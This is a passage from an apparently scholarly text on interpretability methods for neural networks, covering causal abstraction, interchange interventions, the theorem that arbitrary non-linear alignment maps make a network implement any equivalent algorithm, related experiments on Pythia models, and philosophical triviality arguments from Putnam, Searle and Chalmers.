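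But this stipulation can fail, as it did when B1 was wrongly paired with u1 and u3, and inputs with different values of B1 shared one network state. Swaps from two such inputs must have the same effect on the network, yet the model predicts opposite answers, so one of the two predictions is wrong for every base. Perfect IIA therefore guarantees that the network has different states for the cases the model distinguishes, at least where the difference matters to the output. Only the names of the values are still arbitrary. The state for two smiling faces is labeled "1" in one circuit and "0" in the other, but in both it is the state the network enters when A3 and A4 are equal, so its content is the same, just as a temperature is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

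An analyst does make a mistake if she changes the interpretation but not the mechanism. If she keeps B2 = XNOR(A3, A4) but says that B2 = 1 means "the faces differ", she is wrong, because B2 is 1 when both faces smile. A name can also become testable when it affects the output, as the numbering of the months did in *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a criterion that fits this reply. Two high-level models are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. The original and renamed circuits meet this condition, so they are the same claim about the network written in two notations.

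Choosing how finely to divide the states is less trivial. In the hand-built network, u3 and u4 are (1,0) when only the first face smiles and (0,1) when only the second does. An analyst could therefore give B2 the three values "same", "only the first smiles" and "only the second smiles". If the rule for C gives the same result for both kinds of mismatch, this model also passes every swap. It is more than a renaming because it separates two cases that the original circuit does not distinguish.

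*Causal Abstraction* discusses this choice using an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the target's crimson colour caused the peck wrongly suggests that the bird would have ignored scarlet. By that standard the two-valued variable is better, since the rest of the network depends only on the sum of u3 and u4. But this is a standard for good explanations, and the test doesn't favour either choice, since the IIA is 100% for both.

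### New meanings for the inputs and outputs

The reply to renaming relied on A3 and A4 standing for faces. If the analyst changes what they stand for, the content of B2 changes with them. Here are three ways to read the original circuit, with A1 and A2 standing for the two shapes as before:

| Setting | "Faces" reading | "Shapes" reading | "Mixed" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 = 1 | The first face smiles | The third shape is a triangle | The first face smiles |
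| A4 = 1 | The second face smiles | The fourth shape is a triangle | The second face frowns |
| B2 = 1 | The expressions match | The third and fourth shapes match | The expressions differ |
| C = 1 | "Yes" | "Yes" | "No" |

The numbers, the weights and the result of every intervention are the same in all three columns. Interpreting the objects as shapes is quite natural, and *Causal Abstraction* uses a version of the task in which all four objects are shapes.

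The mixed reading is contrived, but it shows how little the experiments constrain the content. For the input (1,1,1,1), the shapes match and both faces smile on the faces reading, so the right answer is "yes", which is what C = 1 means. On the mixed reading, the shapes match but one face smiles and the other frowns, so the right answer is "no", which is what C = 1 means on that reading. On both readings, the network solves the original puzzle correctly for all 16 inputs and the IIA is 100%, but B2 = 1 means "same expression" on the faces reading and "different expressions" on the mixed reading.

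How the data was prepared rules out the mixed reading. If the person who prepared it wrote 1 for a smile in both positions, then A4 = 1 does not stand for a frown. Nobody can find out which coding that person used by intervening on the network.

Philosophers have discussed several problems of this sort, and each fits the case of networks only in part. Shagrir (2001), in *Content, computation and externalism*, describes electronic gates that run on 0 to 10 volts. In one version, a gate distinguishes low voltages (below 2.5), middle voltages (2.5 to 5) and high voltages (above 5). It emits a low voltage if both inputs are low, a high voltage if both are high, and a middle voltage otherwise. Which logical function it computes depends on how an observer groups the voltages:

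| Inputs | Output | If only high counts as 1 | If middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate computes "and" if only high voltages count as 1, but it computes "or" if middle voltages also count as 1. Both groupings describe the gate correctly, so its physical behaviour alone is not enough to choose between them.

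Philosophers disagree about what determines which function a system computes. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir argues that it is determined by what the system's states represent. One of his examples is a system that moves an arm when either or both of its sensors are stimulated. It is naturally described as computing "or", but in another setting the same system would count as computing "and". Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts determine the function without any appeal to content.

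Egan's answer works well for inner states in a causal abstraction analysis. The analyst fixes the grouping of inputs and outputs before she starts. In the experiments by Sutter and colleagues, the inputs translate as themselves and the output translates as the most probable answer. If she then groups together inner states that the rest of the network responds to differently, some of her predictions fail. Interventions can therefore settle much of the doubt about grouping, but not the doubt about faces and shapes. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir likewise distinguish the problem of grouping physical states into abstract states from the problem of interpreting those abstract states once the grouping is settled.

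The mathematician Max Newman's 1928 objection to Bertrand Russell bears directly on interpretation. Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know the structure of the physical world but not the nature of the things in it. Newman replied that we would then know almost nothing about it. If we say only that some relation with a certain structure holds among a collection of things, our claim is true of any collection with enough members. For example, we can list any three objects, and the list gives a relation that orders them. To say anything substantial, we have to specify which relation we mean.

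For a network, the corresponding empty claim is that A3 and A4 each stand for something, and that B2 stands for some relation between those two things that follows the XNOR pattern. Faces, shapes and coins all satisfy this claim. But Newman's objection doesn't make the implementation claim empty, as long as the analyst restricts the alignment maps. She names particular units and tests particular causal relations between them, and she can be wrong, as when pairing B1 with u1 and u3 gave an IIA of only 57%.

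Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), shows that even a complete list of true sentences would not fix what their words refer to. Suppose Ann smiles and Bob does not, so "Ann smiles" is true and "Bob smiles" is false. Now let "Ann" refer to Bob and "Bob" refer to Ann, and let "smiles" apply to each person exactly when the other one smiles. "Ann smiles" is still true, because "Ann" refers to Bob and the other person smiles. "Bob smiles" is still false, because "Bob" refers to Ann and the other person does not smile. If we permute all objects and change every predicate to match, every sentence keeps its truth value even though the words refer to different things.

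The mixed reading of the circuit has the same design, since the change in the meaning of C makes up for the change in the meaning of A4. Putnam's argument was much more ambitious, however. He used it against every attempt to fix reference, including the proposal that causes fix it, because someone could reinterpret the word "cause" as well. An analyst of a network does not need an answer to that. She already speaks a language, and the people who built the dataset can tell her in that language what the numbers stand for. Her problem is that the meaning then comes from them. (Putnam's argument that ordinary objects implement any simple program is a separate one and concerns vehicles, not reference.)

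### Properties that coincide on the tested inputs

Even when everyone agrees that the inputs show faces, several properties of the faces may fit the results. Suppose a researcher uses only two pictures, one of a smiling face and one of a frowning face. Any two inputs then show the same expression exactly when they are the same picture, so "same expression" and "same image" predict the same output for every swap.

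She can tell the two labels apart with new pictures. In the source, the faces are two different people, both smiling. In the base, the shapes match, but one face is smiling and the other is frowning. She then copies the state that supposedly holds B2 from the source into the base. The answer should change from "no" to "yes" if the label "same expression" is right, and stay "no" if "same image" is right.

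This matters for the network in which distributed alignment search first found the two equality judgements, where two objects count as equal only if their random vectors are identical. If each vector stood for a photograph, two different photographs of smiling people would count as different, and "same image" would be a better label than "same expression". "Same expression" is correct only if every smile is encoded as the same vector, so the label depends on how the inputs are encoded before they reach the network. The hand-built network has the same limitation, because every smile is encoded as a 1.

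Geiger and colleagues describe a similar test for a child who can solve the puzzle with shapes and faces. If she can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, and her inner state represents sameness in general, she should solve it with shapes and arrows too. If she fails, the state represents at best sameness within a limited domain. They similarly worry that a variable researchers locate in a network using a narrow set of inputs may exist only for those inputs.

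New inputs can distinguish some pairs of properties but not others. In the version of the task with triangles, squares and pentagons, the network might respond to whether two shapes are the same, or only to whether they have the same number of sides. Testing it on a square and a long rectangle would distinguish these. But polygons with the same number of sides always have the same number of corners, so no test on polygons can show whether the network is comparing sides or corners.

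Intervening inside the network might tell the two interpretations apart better than a new input would. If a network works from pictures and counts sides in one place and corners in another, an experimenter could change one count and leave the other alone, creating a combination that no polygon has. The later state should then change only if it depends on the count that was changed. This requires the network to have separate states for sides and corners. When each shape is given to the network as a ready-made code, as in *Causal Abstraction*, there is no earlier stage to examine, so the test cannot tell the two labels apart.

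### Several algorithms in one small network

So far, only the interpretation of the high-level model has changed, except in the three-valued variant, where the model changed too. Sometimes quite different high-level models pass the test on the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using networks small enough to check all or nearly all the possibilities.

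Their main example is a network that computes XOR perfectly, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They looked for sub-networks that still compute XOR after everything else is removed, and then asked which logic gate each remaining neuron could be computing. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate values with an IIA of 100%.

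| What they counted | Requirement | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-networks | Compute XOR on their own without error | 85 |
| Assignments of logic gates to the neurons of one sub-network | Fit the neurons' activations | 535.8 on average |
| Placements of the two candidate algorithms | IIA of 100% | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms were among the successful placements. In total, the searches produced 45,702 explanations of a network with only seven computing neurons. Only 159 of these, the placements, come from interchange interventions. The other 45,543 had to meet only a weaker requirement, that a neuron's activations can be sorted consistently into the outputs of a gate.

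The gate assignments include a real case of Shagrir's problem. In a second XOR network, one first-layer neuron has a low activation when both inputs are 1, a higher one when exactly one is, and the highest when neither is. The neuron computes "not both" if activations above −0.003 count as 1, and "neither" if only those above 0.321 do. An analyst can group the middle activations with either the low or the high ones, just as an observer can with Shagrir's middle voltages.

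For the same network, Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR and found that four of them passed the interchange test. These four are only two distinct algorithms if we ignore how the values are named. One formula combines "not both" with "at least one", while another combines "both" with "neither" and reverses the result. These two use the same neurons and differ only in which value is labelled 1. The other two form a similar pair. They reach the final answer one step early and then combine it with "at least one" again, which changes nothing. Méloux and colleagues meant to exclude trivial variants, and did ignore swaps of 0 and 1 when they counted gate assignments, but these pairs remained. Their standard setup averaged 2.7 algorithms per network, and merging such pairs would probably lower that number too.

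Removing renamings would not make the explanations unique. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation, and by this measure fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one explanation. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of successful placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working sub-networks, so extra sub-networks are not limited to toy logic tasks. Nobody has made a comparable count for a language model.

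Some algorithms that pass the test on the same network are compatible. For the hierarchical equality task, one high-level model computes both equality judgements, and another computes only the first and does the rest in a single step. The simpler model leaves out the second judgement, B2, so both models can be true of the same network. Other algorithms make conflicting claims about how a network reaches its answer, and researchers can look for further evidence to decide between them.

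Sun and Toneva provide such evidence. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate, and compared the networks' internal representations. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity averaged 0.43 between networks that used different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The choice of algorithm clearly affected the internal representations, even though the networks' answers were almost the same.

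Measurements of the networks can't distinguish two interpretations of the same algorithm. If the numbers from 1 to 10 stood for the playing cards from ace to ten, the 600 networks would have the same weights, activations and similarity scores. Researchers can sometimes rule out rival algorithms by measuring more, but to rule out rival interpretations they need facts about what the inputs and outputs stand for.

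Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control the network. An engineer who wants to turn a "no" into a "yes" can swap u3 and u4 without deciding whether they concern faces or triangles. But someone who claims that the network judges facial expressions needs both a high IIA and evidence about how faces were turned into inputs.

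## What follows if any alignment map is allowed?

To show that a network judges facial expressions, an analyst needs an alignment map as well as an interpretation of the inputs. The maps in the earlier examples were mostly groups of units or rotations, and an algorithm can fail the interchange test under such maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues proved that if the analyst may use any invertible function as a map, then under five assumptions a network implements every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. This includes algorithms whose intermediate steps the network never carries out.

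### A network that never compares two faces

A network with only four possible inputs shows how this can happen. It receives two numbers, x1 and x2, which record whether each of two faces is smiling (1) or frowning (0), and its task is to classify whether the first face is smiling. It copies x1 into hidden unit h1 and x2 into hidden unit h2, then outputs "yes" if h1 is above 0.5. The unit h2 has no effect on the output.

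There is also a roundabout way to do this task:

- B = XNOR(x1, x2)
- C = XNOR(B, x2)

B is 1 when the two faces match. B and the second face together determine the first face, so C always equals x1. This high-level model gives the right answer for all four inputs, but it seems to describe the network falsely, because the network never compares the faces.

Ordinary interchange interventions lead to the same conclusion. If the analyst pairs B with h1 alone or with h2 alone, the IIA is 50%. No linear map gets every swap right either. Under the high-level model, the answer should change from "no" to "yes" when the base is (0,0) and the source is (0,1), and from "yes" to "no" when the base is (1,0) and the source is (1,1). In both cases the source differs from the base only in the second face, so under a linear map both swaps shift the hidden state by the same amount, which cannot raise h1 in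 one case and lower it in the other.

Now suppose the map can be any invertible function. The analyst describes each hidden state with two new coordinates: the value of B and a serial number k that identifies the input.

| Input | Hidden state (h1, h2) | New description (B, k) | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | (0,0) | (1,1) | "no" |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | (0,2) | "no" |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | (0,3) | "yes" |
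| (1,1) | (1,1) | (1,4) | "yes" |
| none | (1,10) | (0,1) | "yes" |
| none | (1,20) | (1,2) | "yes" |
| none | (0,30) | (1,3) | "no" |
| none | (0,40) | (0,4) | "no" |

The descriptions in the bottom four rows arise only after a swap, when B comes from one input and k from another, so the analyst can choose which hidden states they correspond to. For each description, she picks an unused hidden state from which the network gives the answer the high-level model predicts. The numbers 10 to 40 are arbitrary and only keep the states distinct. To make the function invertible over the whole plane, she also has to move six other points, and can leave the rest where they are.

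In one example, the base is (0,1) and the source is (0,0). The faces match in the source, so the high-level model sets B to 1 in the base. The second face in the base is smiling, so a match means the first one is too, and the model outputs "yes". In the network, the base has the description (0,2) and the source has (1,1). Copying B from the source gives (1,2), which the map converts back into the hidden state (1,20), and the network also outputs "yes".

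h1 was 0 in both original runs, so the 1 in the edited state came from the map. The other swaps work the same way, and the IIA over all 16 combinations of base and source is 100%.

The analyst could just as easily have shown the opposite. Suppose a second model computes B in the same way but sets C = x1, so changing B never changes the answer. To make this model pass, she maps each of the four extra descriptions to an unused hidden state that leads to the base's original answer. The two models contradict each other about the effect of changing B, yet each has a map under which it scores 100% on the same network.

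### What the theorem says

The relation in the theorem is called an input-restricted distributed abstraction. Sutter and colleagues give a compact version for algorithms with a single inner variable in *Parasite Features*. Such an algorithm first computes the variable v from the input x, and then computes the answer y from both:

v = f(x) and y = g(x, v)

If b is the base and s is the source, an interchange intervention makes the algorithm answer g(b, f(s)). In the network, the analyst swaps the coordinates reserved for v as in distributed alignment search, but she may use any invertible map in place of the rotation. If N(h\*) is the answer that the rest of the network gives from the edited hidden state h\*, the requirement is

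N(h\*) = g(b, f(s))

for every base and every source.

"Distributed" means that the map can spread a variable over many neurons. The general definition allows several variables in several layers, where each layer has its own map and each variable has its own coordinates. "Input-restricted" means that the copied values must come from running the network on some input, possibly with earlier swaps already in force, so the analyst cannot choose them freely. Requiring agreement only under these interventions is weaker than requiring it under all interventions, but it is what researchers usually test.

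According to Theorem 1, an algorithm is an input-restricted distributed abstraction of a network whenever the two satisfy the five assumptions.

"Any algorithm" here means any algorithm that computes the same function as the network. The definition fixes how the network's inputs and outputs correspond to the algorithm's, so the two must agree on every input when nobody intervenes. For example, no alignment map makes a network that adds numbers implement an algorithm that multiplies them.

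A variable between the inputs and the answer, however, can be any function of the input, as long as later steps still reach the right answer when nobody intervenes. In the puzzle with shapes and faces, it could record whether the number of smiling faces is odd, or whether the first shape and the second face have the same code.

### How plausible are the assumptions?

The five assumptions are:

- **Countable inputs:** it is possible to list the inputs one by one, even if the list never ends.
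- **Injective layers:** two different inputs never produce the same state in any layer.
- **Strict output-surjectivity:** in every layer, each possible answer has at least one state from which the network ranks that answer above all others.
- **Matchable ordering:** each variable in the algorithm can have its own neuron, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, with at least one spare neuron in every hidden layer.
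- **Correctness:** the network solves the task on every input.

Text satisfies the first assumption because there are finitely many texts of each length. So do digital images of a fixed size. Real-valued inputs do not, and in theory these include the vectors in the hierarchical equality task. But computers store such numbers with limited precision, so in practice the set of possible inputs is finite.

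Injectivity is a more substantial requirement, because losing information about the input rules out some algorithms. The hand-built network from the first section is not injective, since its first hidden row is all zeros for both (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,1,1). One algorithm for the puzzle has an inner variable that copies x1. With (1,0,1,1) as the base, setting this variable to 0 should give "yes" and setting it to 1 should give "no". If these values come from (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,1,1), the network is in the same state both times, so no map at that row can make both predictions correct.

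Language models seem to lose very little information about their input. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are almost surely injective before training. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, 2025) extended this to trained models, and to the state at the last token alone. Two prompts can share a state only if the weights satisfy an exact equation. Randomly initialized weights have zero probability of satisfying it, and the probability remains zero after gradient descent. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state.

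Some models are exceptions, such as those that round their activations to a small set of values or give two words identical codes. If an algorithm has variables in several layers, the proof of Theorem 1 also requires edited states, not just those from ordinary prompts, to remain distinct as they pass through later layers. Comparisons between prompts do not test this.

The output-surjectivity that Theorem 1 needs is only that at least one state leads to each answer. For a yes-or-no task, this means one state that leads to "yes" and one that leads to "no". A stronger version would require the network to be able to produce every possible list of output numbers. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that simple networks with ReLU or GeLU units can't do this for substantial ranges of weights, but Theorem 1 doesn't require it. A language model with a very large vocabulary might have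 words that it can never rank first, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

The ordering assumption requires the network to be large enough. The variables B1 and B2 from the puzzle would fit in one hidden layer with three neurons. An algorithm with ten inner variables that each depend on the one before needs at least ten hidden layers. Large language models are large enough for most algorithms that anyone would propose.

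Outside small examples, networks are rarely correct on every input. The theorem still applies if the analyst considers only the inputs the network gets right, or chooses an algorithm that makes the same mistakes.

### How the proof works

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time, and in each layer the map works roughly as it did in the example with two faces. The map must leave the inputs unchanged, and it also leaves unchanged any layer that holds none of the algorithm's variables.

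Suppose a layer holds a variable. Before any swap in this layer, it can be in only countably many states, because there are countably many inputs and earlier swaps. Since no information has been lost, each state determines the values of all the algorithm's earlier variables. Anyone with the state and a copy of the algorithm can therefore work out what the new variable's value should be, even if the network does not compute it.

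The map then lets the variable's value be computed from the variable's own coordinate. In the example, the map wrote B there directly. In the proof by Sutter and colleagues, the map instead gives every coordinate a code number that identifies the layer's entire state, and a separate rule computes the variable's value from the code. There are always enough code numbers, because there are only countably many states and uncountably many real numbers.

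The spare neuron is needed during a swap. Copying the variable's coordinate from the source overwrites the base's code there, but the spare coordinate still holds it. The edited description therefore contains the variable's new value and all the information about the base needed to determine the answer the algorithm would give.

The last step is to find a hidden state from which the network gives that answer, and output-surjectivity guarantees that at least one exists. Because a very small change to a hidden state changes the output probabilities only slightly, all the states close to it lead to the same answer, and there are uncountably many of them. The map can therefore assign each edited description its own hidden state, which keeps the map invertible. The argument then moves on to the next layer.

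The map ends up containing both halves of the algorithm. It relies on f, which gives the variable's value for each input, to describe ordinary states, and on g, which gives the answer after each swap, to handle edited states. The network only has to represent different inputs with different states and be able to produce each answer from some state.

### Can training find such maps?

By the theorem, a suitable map exists, but an analyst who runs distributed alignment search has to find one from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore compared three kinds of map. With the identity map, the neurons stay as they are and the analyst searches for suitable groups of them. Linear maps multiply the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects them. The non-linear maps were reversible residual networks, or RevNets. A RevNet splits a vector in two and adds a function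 of one half to the other, a step that can be undone by subtraction. It repeats this over several layers, and more or wider layers allow more complicated maps.

They first tested these maps on the hierarchical equality task, using a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The trained network answered more than 99% of inputs correctly. They fitted each map on 1.28 million swaps and measured IIA on 10,000 new ones. With flexible maps, they found both equality judgements in all three layers, even where rotations failed.

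More worryingly, the most flexible map reached an IIA above 80% in the first layer of networks with random weights, which had not learned the task. This score is for new swaps, so the map had not just memorised its training examples. As the networks themselves were trained, simpler maps caught up.

A related experiment used networks whose algorithm the researchers already knew. The input consists of three pairs of objects. Let P, Q and R be the statements that the two objects match in the first, second and third pairs, respectively. The correct answer is "true" if P and Q both hold or Q and R both hold. One algorithm computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately and then combines them. Another computes Q and "P or R", and answers "true" if both hold.

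Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to build an algorithm that computes "P and Q" and "Q and R" into a network's second layer. With the identity and linear maps, this algorithm scored about 100% and the alternative, which computes "P or R", scored about 75%, so the test identified the correct algorithm. With a RevNet, which is a more flexible map, the difference almost disappeared. They then trained a network on the "P or R" algorithm. With linear maps, the correct algorithm again scored higher, and the wrong one scored about 65%. With the RevNet, both scored perfectly, so an analyst using that map could not have told the two networks apart.

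They also tested Pythia, a family of language models published with snapshots from different stages of training. The task, called indirect object identification, is to continue texts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses one inner variable to record whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then answers with the other person's name.

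They fitted maps to models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, intervening in the middle layer:

| Model | Does it learn the task? | IIA with a flexible map |
|---|---|---|
| All four sizes, before training | No | Near-perfect |
| 31 and 70 million parameters, after training | No | Lower than before training |
| 160 and 410 million parameters, after training | Yes | Near-perfect |

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. An untrained model cannot meet the theorem's full requirement, because when the base and the source are the same text, the swap changes nothing and the model gives its original answer. Scores near 100% are still possible because nearly all swaps combine two different texts, and in those cases the map can insert the right answer.

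The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer RevNet scored close to 100% throughout training, even on the initial random weights, so its score did not show whether the model had learned anything. RevNets with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. The linear map's IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task and came close to 100% only at the end. But it was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can also learn part of a task by itself.

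### Where the flexible maps fail

In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the required maps are hard to find. They write that the interventions "could not even be learned using multi-layered reversible neural networks". This is correct for one of the algorithms but misleading about the experiments as a whole, since RevNets found near-perfect maps for both equality judgements, for both algorithms in the networks with a known algorithm, and for most of the Pythia models.

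The exception is the algorithm whose inner variable copies the first object in the hierarchical equality task. Its IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The theorem suggests a map should exist, so Sutter and colleagues looked for a failed assumption. To check whether the network had lost information, they compared its hidden states on 1.28 million inputs, with ten random seeds, and found no two identical.

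But in the third layer, the closest two states were only about 0.0003 apart, while the closest two that led to different answers were about 0.09 apart. The information about the first object was probably still present, but only in differences so small that a map would have to magnify them enormously.

The RevNet could not do this for the full set of training swaps, where its IIA never rose above 55%. When the researchers trained it on only 1,000 swaps, it reached more than 99% on those same swaps. They conclude that the RevNet was too small to fit the complicated function in the proof. It could memorise 1,000 swaps, which is very different from finding the first object in the network.

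When the researchers repeated the experiment with five separately trained versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they also could not find a good map for one version that had learned the task. They suspect that they had not trained the map well enough. During training, the IIA often stayed low for a long time and then rose suddenly.

In the main Pythia experiments, the training and test sentences were different but could contain the same names. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely new names, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the flexible map still scored 100% and the linear map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had apparently relied on particular names, whereas the trained model had some structure that carried over to new ones. The high score for untrained models therefore came partly from allowing test sentences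 to reuse names from training.

Geiger and colleagues are right that the theorem alone does not show what an analyst will find in practice. But the experiments show that an analyst can sometimes find a misleading map. Someone who fitted an eight-layer RevNet and tested it on familiar names would have found an excellent match between the algorithm and a model with random weights.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

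An obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which blocks the theorem and gives the right verdict in the example with two faces. But this assumes that networks store the values of their variables linearly, and some do not. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, that store each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as the size of the vector. When the same symbol appears twice, both copies lie along the same line. A linear map cannot give each position its own coordinates in such a network, so an analyst who used only linear maps could miss an algorithm that the network follows.

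Sutter and colleagues call this problem the non-linear representation dilemma. An analyst who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if she allows any map, she will find whatever variables she looks for. There is no agreed way to choose maps that are flexible enough to find the network's variables but not flexible enough to create new ones.

It is unclear how much this matters for language models. Geiger and colleagues say nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This might mean linear maps are usually enough, but researchers who search mainly with them are also unlikely to find counterexamples. The Pythia results seem to favour linear maps, because the linear maps' scores followed what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it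 formally.

Researchers who used probes faced much the same problem. A sufficiently complex probe can learn to compute a property from a network's activations even if the network never computes it. Researchers proposed several remedies, such as checking how easily the probe memorises random labels or reporting its complexity alongside its accuracy, but never settled on one. Interventions, which were supposed to avoid the problem by testing what the network uses, do not avoid it when the map is flexible, because the map can also determine what effect the edited state will have.

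The problem was still open in 2026. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a high-level model matches a system, but acknowledges that the measure cannot by itself exclude maps made complicated enough to pass. One of the partial safeguards it lists is to intervene on several variables at once, which can reveal interactions that single swaps miss. This would not rule out the maps in Theorem 1, because the theorem already covers swaps of several variables together.

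Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They think it is reasonable to say that a network implements an algorithm even when the map is very complicated, because the map lets the analyst control the network. In the example with two faces, she can use B to change the network's answer exactly as the high-level model predicts. But they deny that every such algorithm explains how the network solves its task.

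### Who computes the value?

The theorem does not change the meanings of the inputs. In the example, x1 stands for the first face and x2 for the second, whichever map the analyst uses. The theorem is a problem for the next step, where she infers the content of an inner state from its causal role. The network in the example only copies the two inputs. The comparison takes place in the map, which assigns 1 to the hidden states (0,0) and (1,1) and 0 to the other two. Under this map, B depends on both faces in the right way and affects the answer, so the label "these two faces match" seems justified even though the network does not compare the faces.

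The effect on the answer comes from the map as well. The network ignores h2, so it cannot use the relation between the faces to reach its answer. Swapping B works only because the map changes h1 when it converts the edited description back into a hidden state.

Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar case, using the circuit from the first section in which D1 records whether the shapes match and D2 already holds the final answer. Copying D1 alone has no effect on the output. But the analyst can re-describe the two variables invertibly by defining B1 as D1 and B2 as XNOR(D1, D2). B1 and B2 then behave exactly like the two judgements in the original algorithm.

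The base (1,1,1,0) has D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, so B1 = 1 and B2 = 0. The source (0,1,0,0) has B1 = 0. Copying B1 from the source while keeping B2 at 0 means setting D1 to 0 and D2 to 1. The output follows D2 and switches to "yes", as the original algorithm predicts. The analyst described this as an intervention on a judgement about shapes, but it worked by overwriting the final answer.

Geiger and colleagues say that if a child solved the puzzle this way, we might not want to explain her success by claiming that she represents whether the faces have the same expression. They also warn that looser limits on maps can lead to too many claims about what a system represents. With no limits, an analyst could give the same layer the labels "the faces match", "the number of smiles is odd" and many others, each with a perfect score. The experiment would not count against any of these labels, so it could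 not support the one the analyst prefers.

An interchange intervention that copies a whole state does not have this weakness. Prakash and colleagues copied the whole state at the last token of a story, so they did not need an alignment map. Using one would not have changed the result, because converting a complete state to new coordinates and back returns the same state. A map can affect the result only if some coordinates come from the source and others from the base. The evidence that Llama-3-70B first represents a drink by its order of mention therefore does not depend on the choice of map. An analyst who wants to say which part of that state holds the order of mention has to choose a map.

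## Is this the old objection that every physical system runs every program?

The theorem on unrestricted alignment maps resembles an argument in an appendix to Hilary Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988). Putnam argued that any ordinary object, even a rock, runs every program of a certain simple kind. Philosophers call this a triviality argument, because if every object runs every program, we learn nothing about a brain or a network from being told which program it runs.

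The best-known reply is that a program also determines what would have happened in other circumstances, and the rock does not match the program in those circumstances. This reply does not work against the theorem, because the theorem's maps correctly predict the effects of interventions. The theorem is closer to a less famous result of Putnam's about systems with inputs and outputs.

### The rock and the wall

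Putnam's argument concerns finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed list of states and a rule that determines which state comes next. His example has no inputs and simply alternates between two states, A and B. To show that a rock runs this automaton for seven minutes from noon, he needs roughly four premises, which Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs:

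1. An object implements an automaton if we can pair its physical states with the automaton's states so that each physical state causes the one that the rule requires next.
2. The rock is never in exactly the same complete physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it.
3. Any collection of complete physical states can count as one state for the pairing.
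4. The rock's state in each minute, together with its surroundings, causes its state in the next.

Let s1 to s7 be the rock's states during the seven minutes. By the second premise, they do not overlap. By the third, we can define a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and b as "s2, s4 or s6". The rock then goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, and we pair a with A and b with B. For any other automaton without inputs, we only have to group the seven states differently.

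John Searle made a broader claim in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He argued that computation consists of operations on symbols, such as 0 and 1, and that nothing in physics makes a state a 0 or a 1, so someone has to assign the symbols. He added that a large enough object contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the steps of any given program. He concluded that, under some assignment, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation might avoid this conclusion. He cared more about the claim that someone has to assign the symbols, which would make all computation depend on an observer even if the wall were not running WordStar.

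Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that the symbols are a matter of convention but deny that the computation is. We can call a high voltage 1 or 0, but our choice does not affect whether that voltage opens the next gate. Likewise, the circuit's predictions stayed the same when the analyst renamed the values of B1 and B2. Searle's second premise is therefore mainly about interpretation, while Putnam's rock raises a problem about implementation.

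### What the rock would have done

Chalmers rejects Putnam's first premise as too weak. On his view, an object implements the automaton only if it would go from a to b whenever it was in a, however it got there. The rock fails this condition in two ways. If its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:01, it might have ended up in a state outside b. Also, most automata have states that a given run never reaches. If the rule takes one such state, C, to another, D, the rock must have a state that corresponds to C and leads to a state that corresponds to D, and Putnam's construction provides neither state.

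In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) answers with a weaker claim, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton on a single run. Chalmers already grants that Putnam's rock does this but denies that this is enough for implementation. The same difference between matching states and implementing appears in networks, where a recording of D1 matched "the shapes match" on every input even though nothing used D1.

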